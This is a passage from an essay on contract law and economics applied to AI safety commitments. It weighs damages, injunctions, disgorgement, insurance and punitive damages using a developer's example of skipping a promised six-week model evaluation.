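Shavell later used the same reasoning in *Specific Performance Versus Damages for Breach of Contract* (2006) to distinguish two types of contract. He concludes that parties to a contract to produce goods would tend to prefer damages, because production may turn out to be very expensive. Contracts to transfer existing property, such as a house, don't carry that risk, so specific performance looks more attractive. A promise to invent a new safeguard is a production contract, while a promise to give an auditor access to a finished model is more like a contract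 to transfer property.

A weakness of the argument from ignorance is that the developer pays the same $2 million whether it releases early because the test has become useless or because it wants the revenue. Klass points out that even economists who accept efficient breach would punish an opportunistic one, in which a party takes the benefit of a bargain and then refuses to pay its share of the cost. Posner himself wrote that the law might as well "throw the book at" a promisor who merely exploits the promisee's vulnerability.

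Klass also argues that it is rarely efficient to break a duty to keep records, share information about performance or permit audits. These duties are meant to help the other party discover a breach and recover its loss. Many procedural safety commitments are of this kind. A developer that shuts out an auditor mainly makes its other breaches harder to prove, and its inability to predict the future does little to excuse that.

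### Renegotiating a court order

According to Klass, hardly any economist still defends the simple theory of efficient breach. One main objection is that specific performance can be as efficient as damages. Alan Schwartz argued this in 1979, and Ulen's *The Efficiency of Specific Performance* (1984) proposed making it the routine remedy. Both relied on the fact that a promisee who has won a court order can agree not to enforce it in exchange for payment. This reasoning draws on the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain easily, a legal right will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who had it first.

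Suppose a court forbids the developer to release its model until the six weeks have passed. The testing body would lose $2 million from an early release, so it should accept any larger payment to allow one. The developer would pay up to $400 million. Any price in between leaves both better off than waiting would, with a combined gain of $398 million. If they split that gain equally, the developer pays $201 million and each side comes out $199 million ahead.

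The model is released early whether the court awards damages or grants the order. The remedy only changes how the two sides divide the money. This is awkward for anyone who cares about the evaluation itself, because a court order protects the delay only as long as the testing body refuses to sell its right to it. A testing body would turn down $201 million only if it valued those six weeks for reasons that its $2 million loss does not reflect.

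If both remedies lead to the same outcome, the choice between them depends on which is cheaper to use. Ulen argues that parties to a contract can usually settle a dispute for less than it would cost a court to resolve it. Schwartz's argument, as Jody Kraus sets it out in *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (2007), depends on whether substitutes are easy to buy. If they are, the promisee can get one elsewhere, and the market price shows what it has lost. If they are not, proving the loss in court is likely to cost at least as much as negotiating a release, and damages tend to leave the promisee short. Nobody else can sell the testing body a delay in the release of this model, so on Schwartz's argument it should be able to get an order compelling the developer to perform.

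Negotiation could still go badly. The developer and the testing body can only deal with each other, and neither knows how far the other will go. They also have a lot to argue about, because the top of the bargaining range is 200 times the bottom. Delay reduces the amount the developer would pay. After three weeks of talks, it has lost $200 million and would pay at most $200 million to avoid the remaining three weeks. A testing body that wants money should therefore settle quickly, while one that wants time to evaluate the model can get some by negotiating slowly.

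Friedmann warns in *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared* that a very large payment may also look like extortion. In his example, a landowner pays $250,000 to escape a building contract, a little over three times the $75,000 the contractor would have made from it. A payment of $201 million would be about a hundred times the testing body's loss, and a judge who expected it might hesitate to grant the order.

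Nobody has settled which remedy is cheaper overall. Klass notes that there is very little data, and quotes the contract scholar Ian Macneil's complaint that theorists can easily choose the costs that prove whatever they want. The answer probably also varies by type of contract.

### Who should keep the gain from a breach

Other critics object that efficient breach gives the promisor all the profit from breaking its word. Friedmann (1989) made an influential attack in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*. According to Mahoney (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, Friedmann studied the costs of bargaining in various kinds of contract and concluded that remedies worth more than the promisee's loss would generally be efficient. In his later chapter, Friedmann describes an award of damages in place of performance as a forced sale of the promisee's right. The law does not let people take a neighbour's car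 whenever they value it more and will pay for it, and critics see no reason to treat a contractual right differently.

Friedmann imagines a seller who agrees to sell a property for $10,000 and then receives a $50,000 offer from someone else. The property can reach the higher bidder without a breach, because the first buyer can take delivery, resell it and keep the extra $40,000. Efficiency is therefore no reason to give the profit to the seller.

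This reasoning is less helpful to the testing body, which could not release the model itself and earn the $400 million. Friedmann also accepts "tolerated breach", where keeping a promise would cost the promisor more than it would benefit the promisee. His example is a landowner who orders a four-storey building for $500,000 shortly before a change in planning rules allows thirty storeys on the site. Putting up the small building and then demolishing it would be pointless. Friedmann's test is whether the two parties, if merged into one company, would still perform the contract. A merged developer and testing body that counted only the $400 million and the $2 million would release the model at once.

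But Friedmann argues that courts often miss part of the promisee's loss because they measure it by market value. In the English case *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1996), a builder made the diving area of a swimming pool 6 feet deep instead of the promised 7 feet 6 inches. This did not affect the pool's value, and the owner received £2,500 for loss of amenity, far less than a new pool would have cost. A testing body that exists to prevent disasters might similarly value a six-week evaluation at much more than any loss in its accounts, and it would struggle to prove an amount in court.

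Brooks proposes an "efficient performance hypothesis" that lets the promisee decide. When a promisor tries to back out, the promisee can either insist on performance or take what the promisor would gain by not performing. The promisee then has to compare the value of performance with its cost, as the promisor does under efficient breach. If the delay cost the developer $1 million and was worth $2 million to the testing body, the testing body would insist on it. If the delay cost $400 million, a testing body interested only in money would take the $400 million. The decision is as efficient as under expectation damages, but the developer makes no profit from breaking its word.

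Kraus replies that this would be hard in practice. A promisee knows roughly what it has lost, but it usually can't see what the promisor stands to gain. The testing body would have to prove in court how much the developer would earn by waiting and by releasing early. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files, and forecasts of sales over six weeks would be easy to dispute.

### A promise to perform or pay

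In *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011), Markovits and Schwartz reject both the theory of efficient breach and its critics. They call the theory "vacuous" because every remedy leads to an efficient result when bargaining is costless. But they defend expectation damages on other grounds, although Alan Schwartz had argued for specific performance in 1979.

Under the dual performance hypothesis, a commercial promisor typically promises either to deliver the goods or to pay the promisee what it would have gained from them. A seller who pays instead of delivering has therefore kept the promise. Critics find this a strange account of what people mean. Frederick Pollock, an English jurist, objected in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants a coat, not insurance against going without one.

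Markovits and Schwartz answer that the buyer shares the gain from nonperformance through the price. If buyers had a right to specific performance, sellers would sometimes have to pay them for a release, and would charge more to cover this. With damages, sellers avoid that cost and competition lowers the price. Buyers do as well on average as they would with specific performance, and they save the expense of negotiating a release.

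In the release-delay example, suppose both sides think at signing that the delay has a one-in-ten chance of costing $400 million and will otherwise cost little. A right to a court order would then be worth about $20 million to the testing body, a tenth of the extra $199 million it could expect from selling its consent. The developer would want about $20 million in better terms in return. A testing body with only $2 million at stake could hardly afford this and would probably accept damages.

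The argument works less well for safety commitments in general. A published safety policy has no price to adjust, and its readers have not agreed to accept money in place of performance. Markovits and Schwartz limit their argument to commercial transactions and say that offering a friend $50 for cancelling dinner would be a category mistake. They also defend damages only as the default, and would let parties choose specific performance in the contract. On their view, a testing body that wants the delay itself should get the developer to agree to specific performance in the contract.

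Kraus suggests another reason the parties might choose damages. They may agree that the promisor has a moral duty to perform but want the courts to enforce only a duty to pay, relying on conscience and reputation to secure performance. A developer could sincerely promise to wait six weeks and still refuse to let a judge control its release date. The testing body might accept this if it trusted the developer, but it would have little protection if that trust proved misplaced.

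### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed classified legal rights by who holds them and how the law protects them, which makes these disagreements easier to follow. Under a property rule, nobody can take a right without the holder's consent, so anyone who wants it has to agree a price with the holder. A liability rule lets someone take the right without consent if they pay an amount set by a court. If a right is inalienable, the holder cannot give it up even willingly. For example, people cannot sell their votes or sell themselves into slavery.

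Expectation damages protect a promisee with a liability rule, and specific performance with a property rule. If the testing body's right to the delay were inalienable, the developer would have to wait six weeks even if the testing body wanted to accept money to waive the delay. Under the other two rules, the developer would release the model early, provided the testing body cares only about its own finances.

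| Rule | Who decides whether to release early | When the model comes out | What the developer pays | Developer's gain from not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages (liability rule) | The developer | Immediately | $2 million | $398 million |
| Court order that the testing body can waive (property rule), with the gain split equally | Both must agree | As soon as they agree | $201 million | $199 million, less any cost of haggling |
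| Brooks's rule | The testing body | Immediately | $400 million | Nothing |
| Inalienability | Neither | After six weeks | Nothing | None |

The right can also belong to the promisor. As Brooks explains, a court could leave the promisor free to do as it likes and protect that freedom with a property rule, so the other party would have to pay for performance. Most readers of a voluntary safety policy are in roughly that party's position. To get a developer to delay a release worth $400 million to it, they would have to offer at least that much. A court could instead protect the promisor's freedom with a liability rule. The testing body could then force the developer to wait, but would have to compensate it.

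An inalienable right suits a promise that the promisee should not be free to sell, usually because the promise protects someone else. But it removes the flexibility that makes damages attractive. If the test became useless or researchers found a safer measure, a developer and testing body that agreed on a change would still need permission from whoever made the rule.

### What the case for damages assumes

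According to Mahoney, the standard economic case for expectation damages assumes that the parties want to maximise their wealth and are indifferent to risk, and that renegotiation is too expensive to be practical. It also assumes that the promisor performs either completely or not at all, and that the contract causes no uncompensated gains or losses to anyone else.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful in the release-delay example. The testing body may care more about safety than about wealth. A developer and a testing body that already work together could probably negotiate, and if they can do so cheaply, damages are no longer the only efficient remedy. The developer could also perform in part, such as by allowing a hurried two-week evaluation, and it would be hard to tell how much of the $2 million that saved.

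The theory also requires the promisor to know the promisee's loss before deciding whether to breach, and to expect to pay all of it. Klass argues that a company rarely knows what its breach will cost the other side, and that the rules of proof tend to make awards too low. If the testing body had only an even chance of recovering its $2 million, the developer would expect to pay about $1 million, and less if the expense of a lawsuit might deter the testing body from suing.

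Even accurate damages can distort what the promisee does. Mahoney imagines a buyer that has ordered a machine and can spend $50 on its factory to make the machine worth $75 more. Full compensation protects the buyer if the seller does not deliver, so the buyer will spend the money even when delivery is unlikely. The testing body might likewise hire staff for an evaluation it suspects will never happen, because the developer will have to cover the cost.

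Klass quotes the economist Robert Cooter's general rule for choosing between a price and a sanction. If officials can accurately measure the harm from a behaviour but don't know how much of the behaviour is desirable, they should put a price on it. If they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm when people don't do it, they should set a penalty high enough to deter them. For AI, officials often know neither what developers ought to do nor how much harm a failure would cause. The best test or safeguard may change within months, which favours a price, but nobody can calculate that price reliably, which favours a sanction.

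The assumption about other people matters most for safety commitments. The $2 million in the example covers only the testing body's loss, not the harm outsiders might suffer from a dangerous model that a six-week evaluation would have caught.

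## Why damages may fail for safety promises

Critics of damages often say that nobody can put a price on safety. They may mean that the loss from a broken promise falls on people who are not party to it, that nobody can prove or estimate the loss, that it exceeds what the developer could pay, or that a developer should not be allowed to break such a promise by paying. These are separate objections, and the law could address some of them without compelling performance.

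### Losses that fall on outsiders

In the release-delay example, the developer gains $400 million by skipping a six-week evaluation and the testing body loses $2 million. Suppose skipping it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. Their expected loss is $1 billion, so the breach is wasteful. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the breach is efficient.

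| Added chance of a $10 trillion harm | Expected loss to outsiders | Net result of an early release for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $9.6 billion loss |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $602 million loss |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $298 million gain |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $388 million gain |

Gains and losses balance at about 1 in 25,000. The developer has the same incentive in every row, because contract damages cover only the testing body's $2 million. A court order has the same problem if the testing body can waive it. If the testing body sells its consent for $201 million, outsiders bear the extra risk and get none of the money.

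Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries even without a contract, could close this gap. A developer that expected to pay for all $10 trillion of harm would treat the $1 billion as its own cost and wait. But as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law generally requires victims to prove that the developer was careless. They must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count.

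A broken safety promise might make carelessness easier to prove. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, so a voluntary commitment that most of an industry adopts can become a legal standard, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. If most developers allowed a six-week evaluation, victims could cite a developer's failure to allow one, though they would still have to show that the evaluation would have caught the problem. Weil would spare them from proving carelessness by extending strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

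Losses to outsiders are a good reason not to rely on contract damages alone, but a weaker reason to compel performance if the victims can prove their losses and collect compensation.

### Losses nobody can prove or estimate

A million deaths, valued at $10 million each, amount to a harm of $10 trillion. American regulators routinely make such valuations. The Department of Transportation, for example, values preventing one death at more than $10 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive these figures largely from the extra pay people accept for risky work. If 100,000 workers each want $100 to accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. The method is crude, but it gives a court a starting point for estimating damages.

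The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Regulators know roughly how many people die on the roads each year, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Suppose developers skip 100 evaluations. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 99% if each skipped evaluation adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% if each adds 1 in 100,000. A court could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which risk estimate was right.

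A court setting damages would need to know how much risk one missing evaluation of one model had added. Published forecasts don't help much because they cover the risk from AI as a whole. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade but called the risk from current models low (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

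A court could sometimes decide without an exact figure for the added risk. If it knew only that the risk lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it could still conclude that the developer should wait when the delay costs less than $102 million and release early when it costs more than about $1 billion. Between those amounts, as with a delay costing $400 million, the answer depends on the exact risk, which no court can determine.

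Courts do estimate uncertain losses. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), one of 50 finalists for 12 theatre engagements lost her chance to be considered because the organiser breached their contract. The jury awarded her £100 although nobody could know whether she would have been chosen, but it at least knew how many finalists and engagements there were. She had also lost something herself, whereas an outsider who only faces a higher risk of catastrophe has a weaker claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle people to sue for damages in federal court, though they may seek an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial.

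Market value can miss what the promisee wanted, as with the shallow swimming pool in *Ruxley*. In 1954 Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse leased their Oklahoma farm for strip mining to a company that promised to restore the land afterwards. The company took the coal but did not do the restoration work, which would have cost about $29,000. A jury awarded the couple $5,000. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co* (1962), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma cut this to $300, the amount the restoration would have added to the farm's market value. The majority reasoned that the restoration was incidental to the lease and that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the economic benefit.

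A judge might treat a safety clause in a commercial contract the same way. If a bank buys access to a model and the developer skips a promised test, the judge could call the test incidental and award only the difference it makes to the value of the access, which may be close to nothing if the model works. But the Oklahoma court said that the cost of performance would ordinarily be the right measure if the work was a main purpose of the contract, so the bank should have the contract state that testing is a main purpose. Damages could then cover what another laboratory would charge to run the test. That amount is fairly easy to prove, although the laboratory would still need the developer's cooperation to run the test. This measure is less useful for a promised six-week delay, because the bank can't buy the delay from anyone else.

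### The Windfall Clause

Proof can be a serious obstacle even when a promise is only about money. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would promise to give away a share of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large, such as more than 1% of the world's economic output. A law student later analysed the clause under English law and concluded that a rational developer would probably break it.

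English courts value a hypothetical loss by weighing the chances, but they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". A breach would probably come early, for example when a developer sells promising technology to a company that never signed the clause. The claimant would then have to persuade a judge that one part of a business might soon earn a noticeable share of world output. The judge might award little or nothing, because that prediction could sound outlandish at the time and the best evidence for it would be in the developer's files.

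Specific performance could be unavailable too, because the clause is a promise to pay money and a court may consider damages adequate. English courts also refuse to order performance when the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise, or when the order would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

The developer therefore has to choose between paying for certain and paying only if it loses in court. Suppose it promised a share worth $50 billion. If the claimant has a 30% chance of winning that sum in court, breach costs the developer an expected $15 billion plus legal fees. Compensation would not normally exceed the promised share, so breach is cheaper than keeping the promise unless the claimant is almost certain to win.

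The law student suggests naming a panel of experts to value the loss, or having both sides agree in the contract that a windfall is not speculative. But the developer would push for sceptical experts and would know more than the panel about its own prospects, and a court might strike down the agreed statement as a penalty. Promising a unique class of shares instead of cash would make a court more likely to order performance. The analysis leaves out reputation and employees' goodwill, which could make breach much less attractive.

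The claimant would also have a stronger case if the profits arrived before the trial, since a judge could hardly dismiss them as speculation. Someone suing over a safety promise can't count on similar evidence, because a risk that never leads to an accident doesn't appear in anyone's financial accounts.

### Losses nobody could pay

A correct award is still worth only what the developer can pay. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and its November 2026 share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Even if victims could collect all of that value, they would recover only 15% of a $10 trillion harm, and the value would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

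This limit weakens the incentive to take care. If the odds of a disaster are 1 in 10,000, a developer that can lose at most $1.5 trillion has an expected liability of $150 million, not $1 billion, so it still gains from an early release worth $400 million. Liability would make it wait only if it had nearly $4 trillion to lose. Weil pointed out in Noema magazine that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets any larger. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

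In the worst case, an AI disaster would leave nobody alive to receive damages. Wildeford mentions the 1911 collapse of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Nobody could have passed that law if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth.

#### Insurance

Insurance increases the amount a developer can pay in damages, and an insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to demand safeguards. It can audit clients, charge more for riskier conduct and refuse to cover companies that ignore its safety standards. But Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insured clients also have less reason to be careful, so insurance can increase or reduce safety overall. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks it could improve safety if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes. He favours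 a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by a few major developers, and would not let a developer rely on an insurer it owns alone.

Today's insurance market is nowhere near able to cover a $10 trillion harm. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

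Several start-ups now sell AI insurance or help insurers price the risk, as an employee of one of them wrote for the Institute for Law & AI. They may need time to become good at it. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature but never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

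Trout has also proposed two ways to involve the law more directly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not it was careless, up to a cap that kept the risk insurable. Trout argues that little would be lost by capping liability, because a company can't pay more than it has anyway.

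*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers in advance according to the risk they create. Neither a developer nor a government could compensate anyone for human extinction, but a $1 billion charge for skipping a promised safety evaluation would make a developer wait until the evaluation was done. Officials would still need the probability of extinction to set the charge, and that probability is unknown.

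#### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation, to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster leaves no one to collect the money. If an AI system caused a small disaster, its developer would also have to pay for the expected harm from any larger, related disaster that the developer had risked causing.

Suppose that skipping the evaluation adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of a lesser incident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer face that $1 billion expected loss, the court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the lesser incident happened. Anthropic could just about pay that from the $131 billion it has on hand. If the lesser incident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening,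 the award would have to be $1 trillion, more than seven times what the company has.

Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expected few small incidents before a catastrophe. Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how much the measures that prevent small incidents also reduce that risk. Trout doubts that courts could find suitable small incidents and thinks developers would receive a very noisy signal about what to do.

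Punitive damages face considerable legal obstacles. American courts seldom award them for breach of contract, and in tort they generally require malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing an award on injuries that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example would be 2,000 times the compensation.

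Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, though it would still have to be constitutional. A statute could also require insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a developer could not start training until an insurer agreed to provide coverage.

A court order that stops a dangerous release works whether or not the developer could pay for the harm. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against five developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Anthropic's warning about insurance as evidence of the danger. That law does not let private claimants recover damages, so the nonprofits could not have sought them instead.

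### Promises that should not be for sale

Some people would object to letting a developer pay damages instead of keeping a safety promise, even if the court knew every probability and the developer could compensate every victim. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that morality requires promisors to do what they promised, and that contract law diverges from this duty when it treats payment as an adequate substitute. But she does not argue that courts should enforce every moral duty, so her account supports the view that a deliberate breach is wrong more than it supports any particular remedy.

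Justice Irwin took a firmer view in his dissent in *Peevyhouse*: the couple were entitled to specific performance and, since the company had not performed, to the cost of the restoration work. They had refused to sign the lease without the restoration clause, and the company could have estimated the cost beforehand. Irwin thought the majority had ignored "the solemnity of the contract".

One objection is that people trade safety for other benefits every day. A national speed limit of 20 miles an hour would save many lives, but hardly anyone wants one. Releasing the model early might also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research. And if no benefit could justify an added risk, the developer could not justify releasing the model even after the evaluation, since no evaluation removes all risk.

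The objection is more persuasive when it concerns who makes the trade. Drivers share the risks and benefits of driving, and elected governments set the speed limits. But when a developer pays a testing body to waive an evaluation, the two are trading a risk that falls mostly on other people. Making the right to an evaluation inalienable would prevent this. Requiring a public body's consent would also prevent it, and that body could still allow an early release for a good reason.

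The usual method of pricing risk is also hard to apply to extinction. A worker who accepts $100 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million to die for certain. Even if a regulator ignored this and valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, the total would be $80,000 trillion. The six-week delay would be worth $400 million if it removed a 1 in 200 million chance of extinction. Many philosophers would also count the loss of all future generations, so an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. A government can make such comparisons without believing that any payment would make up for the loss.

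### Taking the developer's profit

Disgorgement is a possible middle course between compensation and compelled performance. It requires the court to work out what the developer gained by breaking its promise, which may be easier than working out what everyone else might have lost.

In the best-known American example, Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

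In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without the agency review he had promised. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority reasoned that the actual harm generally could not be quantified, that token damages would deter nobody, and that taking the profits was a "swift and sure" remedy. The Court also left in place an injunction requiring him to submit future writings for review. Three dissenting justices objected that Snepp had not revealed any secrets, which was what the promise was meant to prevent, and that no statute or contract term provided for this remedy.

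A developer that skips an evaluation is in a similar position. Its model may turn out to be harmless, but the testing body has lost the chance to check before release. Taking the $400 million from the developer would remove the financial reason for the breach without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It would also largely avoid the insolvency problem, because the developer would be giving up money it had gained.

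The Supreme Court relied heavily on the special trust between Snepp and the CIA, and a developer does not usually owe a testing body the same loyalty. But the Court has since ordered disgorgement without such a relationship, in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015). Nebraska had used more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. The Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million from its gains, because Nebraska had knowingly taken a substantial risk of breaching the agreement. The ruling may not extend to private contracts, since the agreement was also federal law after Congress approved it.

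Disgorgement would also discourage some efficient breaches. If the added risk is 1 in 100,000, an early release makes society $298 million better off overall, but the developer has no reason to go ahead unless the testing body agrees to share the gain. If the testing body would receive the whole $400 million after a breach, it might hope for one. A legislature could remove that incentive by sending the money to a public fund.

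The deterrent also depends on the breach being detected. Snepp's book was on sale to the public, whereas a developer might skip an internal test without anyone outside noticing. If the developer had a 50% chance of getting caught, it would expect to lose $200 million and still have a net gain of $200 million.

Even when the breach is obvious, the gain may be hard to prove, which was Kraus's objection to Brooks's rule. Customers who join during the six weeks may stay for years, and the developer would argue that many of them would have come anyway. Its leaders might also care more about being first than the profit.

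Finally, a court can take profits only after the developer has made them, and by then the public has the model. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy, and the evaluation can no longer keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it.

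## Court orders to perform or to stop

A court order can stop a release before it happens, whereas damages and disgorgement come afterwards. But a judge in a common law country may refuse to issue the order even if the developer admits it broke a binding contract.

Suppose the developer in the release-delay example announces on Monday that it will release its model on Friday, without the six-week evaluation it promised. The testing body asks a judge to forbid the release. The judge will consider whether money could make up for the breach, whether the promise is definite enough to enforce, what hardship an order would cause, how much supervision it would need and how it would affect the public.

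### The four-factor test

American federal courts take their test for permanent injunctions from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). A claimant must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that damages are inadequate to compensate for it, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent, and the Supreme Court rejected the practice, followed by the appeals court for patent cases, of granting injunctions almost automatically after such a finding.

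Federal judges now apply this test to many other disputes, including contracts. State courts have their own, similar rules. In California, a judge may forbid a breach of contract if money would not give adequate relief, or if the right amount would be extremely difficult to work out.

Irreparable injury and inadequate damages are largely the same requirement. A testing body that complained only of losing $2 million in fees and preparation would show neither, because the developer could repay the money. It should instead complain that it lost six weeks of access to the model before public release, because it cannot buy that access from anyone else.

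The hardship factor favours the developer, which would lose $400 million by waiting, though a judge may discount a cost that the developer knowingly accepted when it signed. The public interest factor lets the judge consider people outside the contract, whose losses contract damages don't cover. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, the expected harm equals the developer's loss when the added risk is about 1 in 25,000, so she would only have to decide whether the risk is above or below that level. The developer would probably argue that the public also loses from waiting.

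### Performance for someone else's benefit

A court can order performance even when the promisee's loss is small. In 1962 Peter Beswick, an English coal merchant, transferred his business to his nephew, who agreed in return to pay him £6 10s a week for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After Beswick died, the nephew paid her once and stopped.

English law did not then let the widow sue in her own name, because she was not a party to the agreement. But as administrator of her husband's estate, she could sue in his place. The nephew argued that the estate had lost nothing and that he owed it only 40 shillings in nominal damages. In *Beswick v. Beswick* (1967), Lord Reid called that result "grossly unjust", since the nephew would keep a business he had barely paid for. The House of Lords ordered him to pay the annuity.

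A testing body is in a similar position if a developer skips an evaluation that would mainly have protected outsiders and the body itself loses little. It could cite *Beswick* to argue that damages are inadequate because its loss is small, so the court should order the evaluation. A California judge would not have to follow an English case, and might distinguish it because the nephew had already received the business and a weekly payment of £5 is much easier to check than an evaluation.

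### Comparing the costs of the two remedies

In *Walgreen v. Sara Creek* (1992), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against what the defendant called an efficient breach, an idea Posner had earlier made famous. Walgreen had run a pharmacy in a Milwaukee shopping mall since 1951, and its landlord, Sara Creek, had promised not to rent space there to another pharmacy. In 1990 Sara Creek decided to bring in a discount chain with a pharmacy the same size as Walgreen's. The trial judge's injunction forbade this until Walgreen's lease expired, about ten years later.

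Posner compared the benefits and drawbacks of injunctions and damages. An injunction leaves the parties to value the loss by negotiation, which he thought more accurate than a battle of experts in court. But it may need continuing supervision and may harm third parties, and the two sides, who can deal only with each other, may waste a lot of time haggling. Damages avoid these problems but can be expensive and difficult to calculate accurately. If neither remedy is better overall, the judge should refuse the injunction.

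In Walgreen's case, a court awarding damages would have had to forecast a shop's profits for ten years and guess how much a competitor would reduce them. The injunction only barred Sara Creek from signing one lease. Posner contrasted this with a promise to keep the shop's entrance clear of snow. A court would have to supervise an order to clear the snow, and Walgreen could easily hire someone else to do it and send Sara Creek the bill.

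A promise not to release a model before a certain date resembles the promise not to rent to another pharmacy, because the loss is hard to calculate and anyone can see whether the developer has complied. A bigger problem is how much the testing body could demand for giving up the order. Posner gave the example of a cement factory that cost $45 million to build and did its neighbours less than $200,000 of harm. New York's highest court let the factory keep running if it paid them permanent damages, since they could otherwise have held out for tens of millions. The factory's cost was more than 225 times the neighbours' loss, and the developer's $400 million is 200 times the testing body's. A judge who considered only the two parties might well refuse the order.

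### Orders to keep a business running

English courts have been particularly reluctant to order a company to carry on an activity. In May 1995 Argyll closed its Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre, although its lease required it to keep the shop open until 2014. The shop had lost about £70,000 in the previous year, and refitting it would have cost more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade there anyway. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997, as Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* records. By then Argyll had transferred the lease, so the order never took effect.

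Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to achieve a result from orders to carry on an activity. A judge can check a result by looking once at the finished work, which is why courts sometimes order a builder to build. The parties may have to return to court repeatedly over an order to carry on an activity. The court can enforce such an order only by punishing people for contempt, and Hoffmann thought making managers work under that threat was "no way to run a business".

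He also found the lease too imprecise. It required Argyll to keep the premises "open for retail trade" but didn't specify how much trade Argyll had to do or how much of the floor it had to use. A reluctant tenant could do the minimum and dispute whether the lease required more. He noted that a promise can be definite enough for an award of damages but too vague for a court to order its performance.

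A judge would have the same trouble ordering a developer to maintain a safety team. The company could staff the team with its least useful employees and give them little to do. But Hoffmann relied partly on both companies having purely financial interests, which meant they must have expected damages to be the remedy. A promise meant to prevent a disaster serves more than financial interests, and the parties can state in the contract that they expect a court to order performance.

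### Agreeing on the remedy in advance

Companies that agree to merge routinely stipulate that a court can order specific performance if one side breaches. In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The agreement said that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach and that Twitter could obtain specific performance, although it could force Musk to complete the purchase only if his lenders' money was available. In July Musk said he was pulling out. Twitter sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery four days later, and the judge set a five-day trial for October. Musk changed his mind shortly before the trial was due to start and bought the company on 27 October.

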